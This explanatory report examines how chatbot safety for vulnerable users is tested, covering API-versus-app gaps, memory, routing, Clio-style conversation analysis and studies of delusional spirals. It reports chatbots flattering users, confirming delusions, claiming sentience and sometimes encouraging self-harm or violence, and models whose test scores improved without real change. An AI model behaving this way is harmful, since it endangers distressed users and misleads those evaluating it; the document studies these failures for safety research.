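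The main weakness of a replay is that the user cannot react to the new reply. In the conversation about the sister, the woman asks about skipping Friday's dinner. Suppose a newer chatbot suggests going for an hour and sitting next to the friend she trusts most. She might go, or explain what she is afraid of. But the next test message comes from the original transcript, where the old chatbot had told her that rest was a good reason to stay away. In that message, she tells the chatbot that it is the only one who understands her.

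The newer chatbot therefore has to continue a conversation that it might never have led her into. It could look worse than it is because it inherits the old chatbot's mistakes, or better because its own mistakes can't build up. The same limitation applied when Williams and colleagues replayed ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

Testers could combine the two methods by starting with a real conversation and letting a simulated user continue it. After the chatbot's first new reply, though, the test would again depend on how well a language model predicts what that person would have said.

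### Training towards a test

A test can also become less informative when developers use it to improve their models. Juneja and Lomidze suggest training companion chatbots with the harmful replies they found and using their classifier to penalise new harmful replies. This could make the chatbots safer, but if a company then repeated the test with the same personas and classifier, a better score might only show that the chatbot had learned to avoid what this classifier penalises.

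Spiral-Bench carries a similar risk because its materials are public. A model trained on its conversations might learn to push back when someone writes in lowercase about mysterious signals, but still encourage a businessman who writes in ordinary prose about a mathematical breakthrough, as ChatGPT did with Allan Brooks.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes training at Anthropic that failed to carry over in this way. The researchers trained older Claude models on cases similar to those in a test of fictional dilemmas. The models' scores on that test improved, but their results on separate audits did not. Other kinds of training carried over better. When the researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the test fell almost to zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing such a dilemma.

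Developers therefore need some tests that they never use for training, with different personas, a different model playing the user and a different grader. Zhou and colleagues also recommend having people repeat a small part of each simulated test, including easy and hard cases, to check whether the systems' ranking stays the same. This is straightforward when the task is changing a flight, but for a suicidal crisis, actors or clinicians would have to play the user, because it would be unethical to recruit people in real danger for such a test.

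## Is the system being tested the one people use?

Realistic simulated users and careful graders are little help if the test runs on a different system from the one people use. Most simulated users talk to a model through the API, but the public uses an app, where the company has added instructions, stored notes, filters and software that picks which model answers. The table lists the main additions, with invented examples of what each can do.

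| Layer | What it does | How it can change a reply |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the model the company's instructions | Told to be warm and encouraging, the model praises a risky plan |
| Memory and custom instructions | Add notes from earlier conversations and the user's standing requests | A user who once asked for blunt answers gets a harsher reply than a stranger would |
| Custom character | Tells the model to play a particular personality | A "jealous boyfriend" complains when the user goes out with friends |
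| Routing | Chooses which model answers | A more cautious model takes over when the user mentions suicide |
| Filters | Check messages and replies for forbidden content | The user sees a standard warning in place of the model's reply |
| Age settings | Apply stricter rules to teenagers | The app refuses a romantic role-play that it allows adults |

Each custom character has its own instructions, so a good result for one doesn't carry over to the next, even in the same app.

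Routing is especially awkward for testers because it can depend on what the user has just written. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced a plan to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before it answers), whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) reports that this router was in operation by October 2025. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the switch is temporary and happens message by message, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if the user asks. The Decoder points out that users are not otherwise notified. A tester who selects GPT-4o could therefore receive GPT-5's reply at turn 6 and GPT-4o's at turn 7, and grade both as GPT-4o's.

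Age settings can also put a tester in the wrong version. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), since August 2026 the company has automatically placed users in a separate version if they say they are 13 to 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18. A researcher who poses as a 14-year-old on an account that OpenAI treats as an adult's is not testing the version most 14-year-olds would get. The estimate can change, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, so an account may move to the teenage version partway through a study, though OpenAI emails the owner.

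### The Princeton audit

Kirgis and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, compared the website with the API in the 56 conversations described earlier. The two research assistants and GPT-5 marked each instance of eight behaviours and rated its strength from 1 to 3. A reply with two strong endorsements of a delusion and one mild compliment would score 7 (3 + 3 + 1) for unwelcome behaviour. The table shows the research assistants' average scores per reply.

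| | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-4o, website | ChatGPT-5, API | ChatGPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unwelcome behaviour | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Delusion reinforcement | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All welcome behaviour | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referral to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |
| Pushback | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |

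ChatGPT-4o behaved better on the website than through the API, with 42% less unwelcome behaviour and about eight times as much welcome behaviour. ChatGPT-5 did worse on the website, with 16% more unwelcome behaviour and 36% less welcome behaviour. Testers therefore can't measure the gap for one model and use it to correct API results for another, because the gap may be in the opposite direction.

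An API test would also have exaggerated OpenAI's progress. Between the two models, unwelcome behaviour fell by a factor of 6.5 through the API but by a factor of only 3.3 on the website. Welcome behaviour rose about seventeenfold through the API but by only 35% on the website.

The evidence is stronger for ChatGPT-4o than for ChatGPT-5, though each column of the table is based on only 14 conversations. The published standard errors measure how much a result would vary by chance. By a rough calculation from them, the gap in unwelcome behaviour is 2.7 standard errors for ChatGPT-4o but only 0.4 for ChatGPT-5, which could easily be chance. The gap in ChatGPT-5's welcome behaviour is larger, at 1.8 standard errors.

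Nobody outside OpenAI can say what caused these gaps. Kirgis and colleagues note that the API and website versions could differ in their system prompts, filters, routing or even further training. On the website, ChatGPT-4o showed more welcome than unwelcome behaviour in three of the five conversations about mania or psychosis, but in none of the five about conspiracies. Routing would produce this difference if it sent distressed users, but not users discussing conspiracy theories, to a more careful model. ChatGPT-4o's own training might also have produced it.

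### When the chatbot suggested help

On the website, the two models referred the user to outside help about equally often, but at different times. ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's started low and rose until near the end. ChatGPT-5's pattern is probably safer for someone whose condition worsens during the conversation. One research assistant noted that ChatGPT-4o recommended professional help in the first few turns, but that "suddenly after around turn 7 it switched" and began to escalate.

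At the start of a conversation, ChatGPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated much less on the website than through the API, but after turn 15 it behaved about equally badly on both. A five-turn test would have made the website look much safer than it was for people who kept talking.

The human graders agreed well about referrals to help (kappa 0.73) but much less about sycophancy (0.20) and harmful advice (0.13). Some of their disagreements were about labels, with one grader marking a passage as harmful advice and the other marking it as delusion reinforcement. These disagreements affect the separate scores more than the total. The main results held with either human grader or with GPT-5, so the totals are more trustworthy than the score for harmful advice.

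Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two models on a few topics. They also used ChatGPT's temporary chats so that one test conversation could not influence the next. This turned off ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats, which they suspect helps to reinforce delusions.

### Can testers copy the app's settings?

A larger study looked at whether outsiders can make the API behave like the app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the app, within seconds of each other and with memory switched off.

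One of the nine tests measured sycophancy. The chatbot read a forum post whose writer asks whether they behaved badly and, separately, a version with the moral roles reversed. A chatbot that sides with the writer both times is flattering them, since the writer can't be in the right in both versions. On average, chatbots sided with the writer both times in 20.9% of pairs through the API and 32.8% in the apps. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate was about twice as high in the app (55.8%) as through the API (27.4%). GPT-5.3 Instant was slightly less sycophantic in the app, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

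The researchers then added extracted or published system prompts to their API requests. The average gap between app and API barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 percentage points. Changing the temperature didn't help either. The published prompts may be incomplete or out of date, and the companies may run different versions of a model in the app and the API. The study tested only single questions, so it doesn't show how the gap develops over a long conversation.

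Auditors who can't test an app directly sometimes build a copy of it. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) gives conditions under which this is reasonable, and advises auditors to consider, among other things, whether the chatbot relies on external safeguards that the copy would lack. Khanmigo, a tutoring chatbot, is a good candidate for copying because its maker has named the underlying model and auditors may be able to extract the system prompt. A companion app would be a poor candidate if its model is unnamed, its prompt is secret and it has its own filters.

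### The same name, a different model

A chatbot's behaviour can change while its name stays the same, making earlier test results out of date. Spiral-Bench, the public benchmark that supplied the Princeton audit's opening messages, tested ChatGPT-5 through the API in mid-August 2025. Kirgis and colleagues repeated those 14 conversations in early October, under the same API name. Unwelcome behaviour outweighed welcome behaviour by about ten to one in August, but in October welcome behaviour outweighed unwelcome behaviour by a roughly similar ratio.

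GPT-5 was the only grader in this comparison, and the human graders found a less lopsided result in October, about 2.6 to one. But ChatGPT-4o's API scores hardly changed between the two dates, so a change in the testing method probably doesn't explain the reversal. Later in October, OpenAI announced that it had recently updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress better. The update may have caused the reversal, although the audit doesn't connect the two.

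The API name was "gpt-5-chat-latest", which points to whichever version is newest. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) describes how the company replaced ChatGPT's default model for everyone in May 2026 and still uses this kind of name, "chat-latest", to give developers the new one. Only paying users could keep the old model, for three months, according to CIO and Leader's *ChatGPT just replaced GPT-5.3 with GPT-5.5*.

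Suppose testers collect 3,000 conversations without a failure, and the company replaces the model halfway through. Only 1,500 of those conversations involve the current model, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.2% rather than 0.1%. If the company doesn't announce the change, the testers will publish the wrong figure.

### Memory gives each user a different chatbot

Even when nothing has been updated, two people can be using different systems because the chatbot's memory holds different notes about each of them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually add these notes to the model's instructions (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, *PersistBench*, 2026). If the woman who quarrelled with her sister later asks whether to accept a birthday invitation, the model may also receive a note that she finds her friends exhausting. It would not have that note when answering the same question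 from someone else.

In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 people ask ChatGPT or Gemini the same questions through their own accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the API but only 35% of the time in people's accounts. Memory is one likely reason, though the accounts also differed from the API in other ways.

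A saved note about a user can mislead the model even if it was accurate when it was written. *MemEvoBench* (2026) gives the example of a user with a record of anxiety who now hardly sleeps, doesn't feel tired and talks "a mile a minute" before crashing. These could be signs of mania, but the chatbot relies on the old label and offers more of the same coping strategies. A tester with a new account would not see this mistake, because the account has no saved notes.

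Giving test accounts a realistic memory is hard. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers tried to make ChatGPT remember political opinions by discussing them. ChatGPT saved one view on reproductive rights only after eight messages, and it saved nothing after 11 messages in support of gun rights. The researchers had to explicitly tell it to remember some other opinions. Two testers who follow the same script could therefore end up with accounts that remember different things.

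Some users also create a kind of memory themselves. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* describes people who used rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one session to the next and to check that it was still the same one. Turning off the product's memory would not have given these users a fresh start.

### Does memory make a chatbot more sycophantic?

Experiments suggest that giving a chatbot context about its user often changes its behavior, but the size of the effect varies widely. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* reports a study in which 38 students used a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile, then asked five models for advice about conflicts in which an online community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Without any context, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to suggest that the person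 was at any fault in 30% of its replies, and adding a profile raised that rate by 45 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 36% and rose by 33 points, while GPT-5.1 started at 41% and showed no significant change.

The two models that changed most, Gemini and Claude, changed much less with the full conversations (12 and 2 points, respectively) than with the profiles. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, so that instruction may matter more than the information itself.

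*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller average effect from a larger test at Meta. The researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages that invited unwarranted agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement, so extra text alone did not cause the increase. The users were invented, and each profile was relevant to the message that followed, whereas a chatbot's memories of a real user are often irrelevant to the question.

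Memory software can also keep a user's mistake and lose the correction. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user defended a mistaken view, then asked a model a question on the same subject. They counted how often the model switched from an originally correct answer to the user's wrong one. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7% of the time when given the whole earlier conversation, but 41.2% when given only notes made by the memory product Mem0. On science questions, the rates were 1.1% and 3.5%.

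The notes tended to record what the user believed and leave out the chatbot's objections. Mem0's rate on moral questions was 42.1% when the user had held firm and 6.9% when the user had accepted the chatbot's correction. Accurate notes, by contrast, often led models to correct answers they had previously missed. A company could therefore reduce the problem by storing both sides of a disagreement. The experiment tested three separate memory products, though, and the memory built into ChatGPT may work differently.

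Pulipaka and colleagues report a median sycophancy failure rate of 97% across 18 models, the highest published figure. They had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so their figure is the least useful of those published for estimating how often models fail in ordinary use.

### Carrying warning signs between conversations

Memory can also protect people. If someone writes on Monday that they want to die and on Thursday asks how many tablets come in a packet, the question looks harmless unless the chatbot still has Monday's message. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" for such cases. A specially trained model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, separately from ordinary memory.

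OpenAI tested its changes on difficult conversations written to resemble high-risk situations. Within single long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm, as mentioned earlier, and by 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, they improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, and users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without them.

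Without the starting rates, we can't tell from these gains how many failures remain, but we can calculate a minimum failure rate for the older system in the test on harm to others. If 52% is a relative increase, the starting rate was at most 66%, because anything higher would take the new rate past 100%. At least a third of the older system's responses therefore fell short. If OpenAI meant percentage points, more than half did.

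Safety summaries also make outside testing harder. An auditor who opens a new account for every conversation will never trigger them, and will underestimate how well ChatGPT protects someone who returns in distress. The auditor will also miss harm from mistaken summaries, such as one that records a novelist's plot as the novelist's own plan.

### What would make results comparable

Dated versions would help testers know what they tested. Some API model names already include a date, such as "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05", but an app would need a version number that also covers its system prompt, router, filters and memory software. A company could publish that number and keep the filters' contents private, since revealing them might help people evade the filters.

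Testers also need access that behaves like the app. Kirgis and colleagues ask companies for an automated connection that matches the app as closely as possible, and note that outsiders have no practical way to test ChatGPT's router on a large scale. Wang, Baumann and colleagues automated the apps themselves, but limited their software to 150 messages every three hours, and warn that companies' terms may forbid such automation. At that rate, 3,000 conversations of 20 turns would take 50 days of continuous running. To test memory as well, Wang, Ho and Koyejo want companies to supply anonymised or synthetic user profiles that resemble real ones.

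Companies should also give notice when they change a product's behaviour. If a fix is urgent, they could publish the notice afterwards. Until companies give such notice, outsiders can run the same small set of conversations every week and look for sudden shifts. This would have caught a reversal as large as ChatGPT-5's, but it would miss a change that affects one conversation in 10,000.

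## What do records of real conversations reveal, and what do they miss?

Companies can learn how people use their chatbots from the real conversations they already store. These records come from the system people use, with its memory, filters and router in place. They contain everything the user and the chatbot wrote, but they rarely show whether the user was better or worse off afterwards.

### Warning signs in ChatGPT's users

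In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how common three kinds of warning signs are among ChatGPT's users and in its messages.

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people and 0.15% was about 1.2 million. One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs, while the one for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

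OpenAI says these are initial estimates that may change significantly as its definitions and methods improve. False alarms could also distort them because real cases are so rare. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one message in 20,000, false alarms would make up half of the 0.01% figure for psychosis and mania.

The figures measure how often users show signs of crisis, not how often the chatbot fails. A user may have been manic before opening ChatGPT, and it may have responded well. If ChatGPT became better at helping people in crisis, more of them might use it, which would raise the figures.

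To estimate failures, you also need to know how often the chatbot responds badly to messages with signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI reported that its update had cut inadequate replies by 65 to 80%, but not how many remained. If 5% of replies to these messages were inadequate, there would be 25 failures per million messages overall, compared with 2.5 if the rate were 0.5%.

Newer estimates of the warning signs are hard to find. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, updates the number of weekly users to more than 900 million but gives no new percentages. Multiplying the 2025 percentages by a later number of users assumes that the share of users in distress has stayed the same.

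### Estimates of the chatbot's own failures

OpenAI has also begun to publish estimates of how often its models break its rules in ordinary use. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it used the same method as Williams and colleagues, replaying recent conversations but having GPT-5.5 write the last reply. It estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns, or one in 1,800, might violate its harassment policy.

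On OpenAI's difficult test conversations about harassment, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's replies violated the policy, roughly 300 times the estimated rate in ordinary use. Much of the gap exists because few ordinary conversations come close to harassment. OpenAI expects the true rate in ordinary use to be even lower than its estimate, since other safeguards act on the model's replies before users see them. But it also calls its method of replaying past conversations experimental. When it replayed conversations with the older model that had originally taken part in them, the failure rates differed from those in the real traffic.

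Simulated tests and real use can also give different results on whether a new model is worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes an August update that the company tested with simulated users in extended conversations about self-harm. In these tests, the share of messages that broke its policy rose from 3.3% for the previous model to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm when it tried the new model in online experiments.

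The simulated users were deliberately adversarial and may have put the model under pressure that real users seldom apply. The online experiment may also have been too small to reveal the problem. If each model received 200,000 messages from real users, about 100 would show signs of suicidal thoughts, at OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.05%. If the share of bad replies to those messages rose from 1% to 3%, the expected number of failures would rise from one to three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI said it would investigate the disagreement and keep monitoring the model.

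Companies also record how long people use a chatbot. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI reports that fewer than 2% of teenagers chat for more than three hours straight. We can learn little about these heavy users from the average of under 15 minutes a day. The length of a session also doesn't show what the person was doing, which could be revising for an exam or having a conversation like Allan Brooks's.

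### Analysing conversations that nobody reads

A company can use a language model to summarise conversations, so it can learn what happens in them without having staff read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built for this purpose.

First, a model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Software then turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Next, a method called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups. It places a set of centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. Finally, a model looks at examples from each group and writes a title and summary for it. Anthropic's analysts see only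 these titles and summaries.

To protect privacy, Clio discards groups that come from too few people or conversations, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information. Anthropic checked the results from 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final summaries. This is good evidence but not a mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how an attacker might extract private information from such summaries.

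Analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49, whereas a person who spent four minutes on each would need about 6,700 hours. In a test with 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94% into the right broad subject category, compared with 5% for random guessing. However, recognising that a conversation is about family conflict is much easier than judging whether the chatbot handled it well.

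Because Clio doesn't start from a list of known problems, it can find ones that nobody expected. It can also find patterns across accounts that a reviewer can't see in a single conversation. For example, Anthropic used it to discover a network of automated accounts producing spam to attract search engines.

The same privacy rules can hide rare failures. Suppose Clio discards every group with fewer than 50 conversations. If a chatbot fails in a particular way once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of a million will contain about ten examples. Clio will either discard them or put them in a larger group, whose summary may leave out the failure. Failures can also be missed if the model is asked to describe only what the user wanted. The conversation about the quarrel with the sister might then become "help with writing a message to family and friends", which gives an analyst no reason to look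 further.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Anthropic later used Clio to look for something closer to harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for three ways a chatbot could disempower someone.

- It could distort the person's picture of reality, for example by confirming that colleagues are spying on them.
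- The person could hand over their moral judgements to it, for example by asking it to decide whether their partner is a bad person.
- The person could hand over important actions to it, for example by sending an ex-partner a message it wrote, word for word.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of disempowerment. "Potential" means the conversation could have had this effect. The researchers usually couldn't tell whether it did, because they didn't know what the users valued or what they did next.

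Of the three severe kinds, potential for distorting reality was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two each occurred between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 conversations. At a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 a day with severe potential for distorting reality.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software development made up about 40% of all use, which lowered the overall average, so a company could reduce its average just by attracting more programmers.

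In the worst cases of distorted reality, Claude confirmed users' stories of persecution or divine missions with words such as "CONFIRMED", and users built further claims on each confirmation. Most of these conversations escalated. In the other two kinds, users usually kept coming back for the next verdict or message without delegating more over time, so the problem tended to stay at the same level. A test designed only to detect worsening behaviour would miss it.

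The three measures don't all describe failures by Claude. The ratings for distorted reality depend on what the chatbot wrote, such as whether it confirmed a delusion, while those for judgements and actions depend largely on what the user did, such as repeatedly asking for moral verdicts. Two chatbots that behaved identically could therefore get different rates if one had more users who wanted to be told what to do.

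Opus 4.5 also made mistakes. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human reviewer's, but that is easy to achieve on a four-level scale. A grader that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level unless the right answer was "severe". The 95% figure therefore doesn't show how many of the conversations rated severe really were. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues describe their results as a broad overview, not a precise measurement.

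### When users say what happened

Some users returned to the same conversation and said what had happened to them. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users had sent a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

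These rates probably underestimate the harm. Someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot, or may say so only in a new conversation that the researchers can't connect to the first. People who have adopted a false belief have even less reason to report a problem. Most of them still held the belief and expressed no regret.

Users' ratings didn't reveal the problem either. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings fell below average only when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, often with regret. A company that relied on ratings would therefore tend to miss users who hadn't realised their mistake.

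The same set of ratings suggests that potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it continued over several months and also appeared within each high-risk subject. The models may have changed, or people may have become more willing to confide in them. Claude may also have made fewer ordinary mistakes, so that people rated fewer conversations because of mistakes and personal conversations made up a larger share of the ratings. The records aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

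The study also examined each conversation separately, so if a user said that only Claude understood them, the researchers couldn't tell how often the user had said it before.

### Nineteen people who reported harm

Researchers need full chat histories to follow people over many conversations. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Jared Moore and colleagues obtained the histories of 19 people who had reported psychological harm. Some responded to a survey, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

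The histories contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, or about 250 conversations per person. Half of the conversations had no more than 14 messages, or about seven turns, but a few very long ones raised the average to 82 messages. Even people who spent weeks in a delusion therefore had many short conversations. A company that reviewed only its longest conversations would miss much of what happened to these people.

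The team's grader checked each message against a list of 28 codes, with these results among others.

| What the message contained | Frequency |
|---|---|
| The chatbot showed at least one form of sycophancy | More than 70% of its messages |
| The chatbot attached grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% of its messages |
| The chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% of its messages |
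| The user showed delusional thinking | 15.5% of the user's messages |

The figure for sycophancy depends on a broad definition. It includes messages in which the chatbot summarised what the user had said to show that it understood, which therapists do too. But the chatbots often went further by rephrasing the user's idea, calling it unique and saying it had enormous consequences. In 3.6% of their messages, they claimed that other people admired the user.

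Delusions about the chatbot were also common. All 19 people treated it as sentient at some point, and all expressed friendship or romantic feelings for it. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. One person started by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character in the story. A reviewer who read only the early messages would have seen ordinary creative writing.

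The chatbots responded inconsistently when users expressed suicidal thoughts. They acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4%, and encouraged or helped with self-harm in 9.9%.

The chatbots did worse when users wanted to hurt someone else, discouraging violence in only 16.7% of cases. The study gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 33.3% in one place and 17%, or about one in six, in another. The lower figure may be the share of cases in which they discouraged violence, reported here by mistake.

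### How common is harm?

These histories can't show how often chatbots harm people, because the researchers chose them for the harm they contained. The researchers left out histories with no sign of delusions, so finding delusions in all 19 people doesn't show how common delusions are among other ChatGPT users. For the same reason, the table's percentages, such as the 21% of ChatGPT messages that contain a claim to be sentient, can't be generalized beyond these histories.

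The sample also cannot show which behaviour is most dangerous. In 18 of the 19 histories, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. If one user in 10,000 suffers serious harm and one in ten receives such claims, the risk for those who receive them is about one in 1,000, ten times the average. But if nearly every regular user receives them, people who come to harm are barely more likely to have received them than other regular users. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to look for the same behaviour in the histories of people who used chatbots just as much and were fine.

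A sample of users chosen because they were harmed is still the best way to see how harm unfolds. If one user in 10,000 were harmed, researchers would need about 190,000 randomly chosen complete histories to find 19 such people. With the chosen sample, they could see which messages tended to come before others and what the chatbot did when a user was in danger. They could also identify behaviour to look for, then use a random sample to measure how common it is.

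Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations but had almost no information about the people in them, while Moore and colleagues followed 19 people closely but couldn't estimate how many others are like them. Both studies found chatbots that affirmed users' grandiose beliefs and users who built on each affirmation. The agreement between a random sample and one chosen for harm is reassuring, but language models did most of the labelling in both studies and may share some biases.

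### Does affection make conversations longer?

Moore and colleagues also found that conversations tended to continue for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, they tended to continue for more than 50% longer. The researchers accounted for how far into the conversation each message came.

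Conversations with affectionate chatbots could run longer for several reasons. The affection may keep people talking, as companies might conclude. But people who are already absorbed in a conversation may also become more affectionate, and the chatbot may respond in kind. Loneliness could also make someone more likely both to express affection and to stay up talking.

Conversation records can show a strong but misleading pattern. Suppose a man has 50 chatbot conversations of 20 messages each and, on one very lonely night, another of 200 messages. Romantic messages make up 2% of the short conversations and 20% of the long one. On average, about 70 more messages follow a romantic message, compared with about 22 after any other message. Romantic messages seem to triple how much conversation follows, even if he would have talked just as long without them.

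An experiment could solve this problem, but more transcripts of the same kind would only show the same pattern again. A company could randomly give some users a version that doesn't express romantic feelings, then compare how long both groups keep talking. If the groups were large enough, loneliness and other differences between people would be about equal in both, so any difference in how long they talked would come from the chatbot.

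Longer conversations would not prove harm. Someone may talk to a chatbot for three hours because it is manipulating them, or because they have not felt able to describe their grief to anyone else.

### What happened to the person?

A transcript ends when the conversation does, so it doesn't record what happens to the user afterward. Suppose the woman in the conversation about her sister sends the farewell message and closes the app. The transcript is the same whether she spends a quiet weekend at home and calls her sister on Monday, cuts off her friends for a year, or is in immediate danger.

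Chat records also don't show why someone stopped using a chatbot. The person may have recovered, switched to a competitor or died. Someone who returns every day may depend on the chatbot or find that it helps them cope. Moore and colleagues had a little more information than most researchers because journalists had checked some of the events that users described, but they had no diagnoses or measures of mental health for most participants.

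To find out how a chatbot affects people, researchers have to ask them, preferably before they start using it and again several weeks later. Researchers also need a comparison group, because people often seek help when they feel at their worst, and many would feel better a month later even without the chatbot.

### Trials that follow people for weeks

OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a four-week trial that the company ran with the MIT Media Lab. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 1,000 people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

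People assigned to personal conversations became slightly lonelier than those assigned to open-ended ones, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The voice versions at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Across all groups, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent and to socialise less.

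The result about heavy use is the most likely to mislead, because the researchers randomly assigned each person's type of chatbot but let participants decide how much to use it. Lonely people may have chosen to talk more, so the trial doesn't prove that heavy use made anyone lonelier. The trial also had no group that went without ChatGPT, so it can show that one version was better than another, but not whether using ChatGPT was better than not using it.

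Trials can also show whether an attempt to influence people worked. Suppose a chatbot secretly argues against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject comes up. Reviewers of the transcripts can recognise the attempt, but they can't tell whether anyone changed their mind.

Researchers could find out by randomly assigning people to this chatbot or an ordinary one and asking both groups for their opinions before and after. Even a clear answer might not apply to other kinds of influence, because an opinion about economic policy is very different from a user's belief that a chatbot loves them, especially when the user wants that belief to be true.

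### Why trials can miss rare harm

Trials can measure average effects but are usually far too small to detect rare disasters. If none of 1,000 participants had a psychotic episode, the true rate over the length of the trial could still be as high as 0.3%, by the rule of three. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be 3.6 million people. As with test conversations, lowering that limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 participants without an episode.

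Even a larger trial might recruit the wrong people. Researchers often exclude people in severe crisis, for good reasons, and someone who believes that a chatbot has revealed a conspiracy may not want to answer questionnaires about it. A trial can also be too short. Four weeks may be long enough to measure a change in loneliness, but not to show whether a person's friendships fade over a year.

People dropping out of a study can also distort its results. Suppose 500 people use a chatbot and ten become seriously worse. If six of those ten stop answering and everyone else stays, the researchers will find four cases among 494 people, a rate of 0.8% instead of the true 2%. Drop-out can hide benefits too, if people who feel better lose interest in the study. Researchers should therefore report how many people left each group and try to contact them to find out why.

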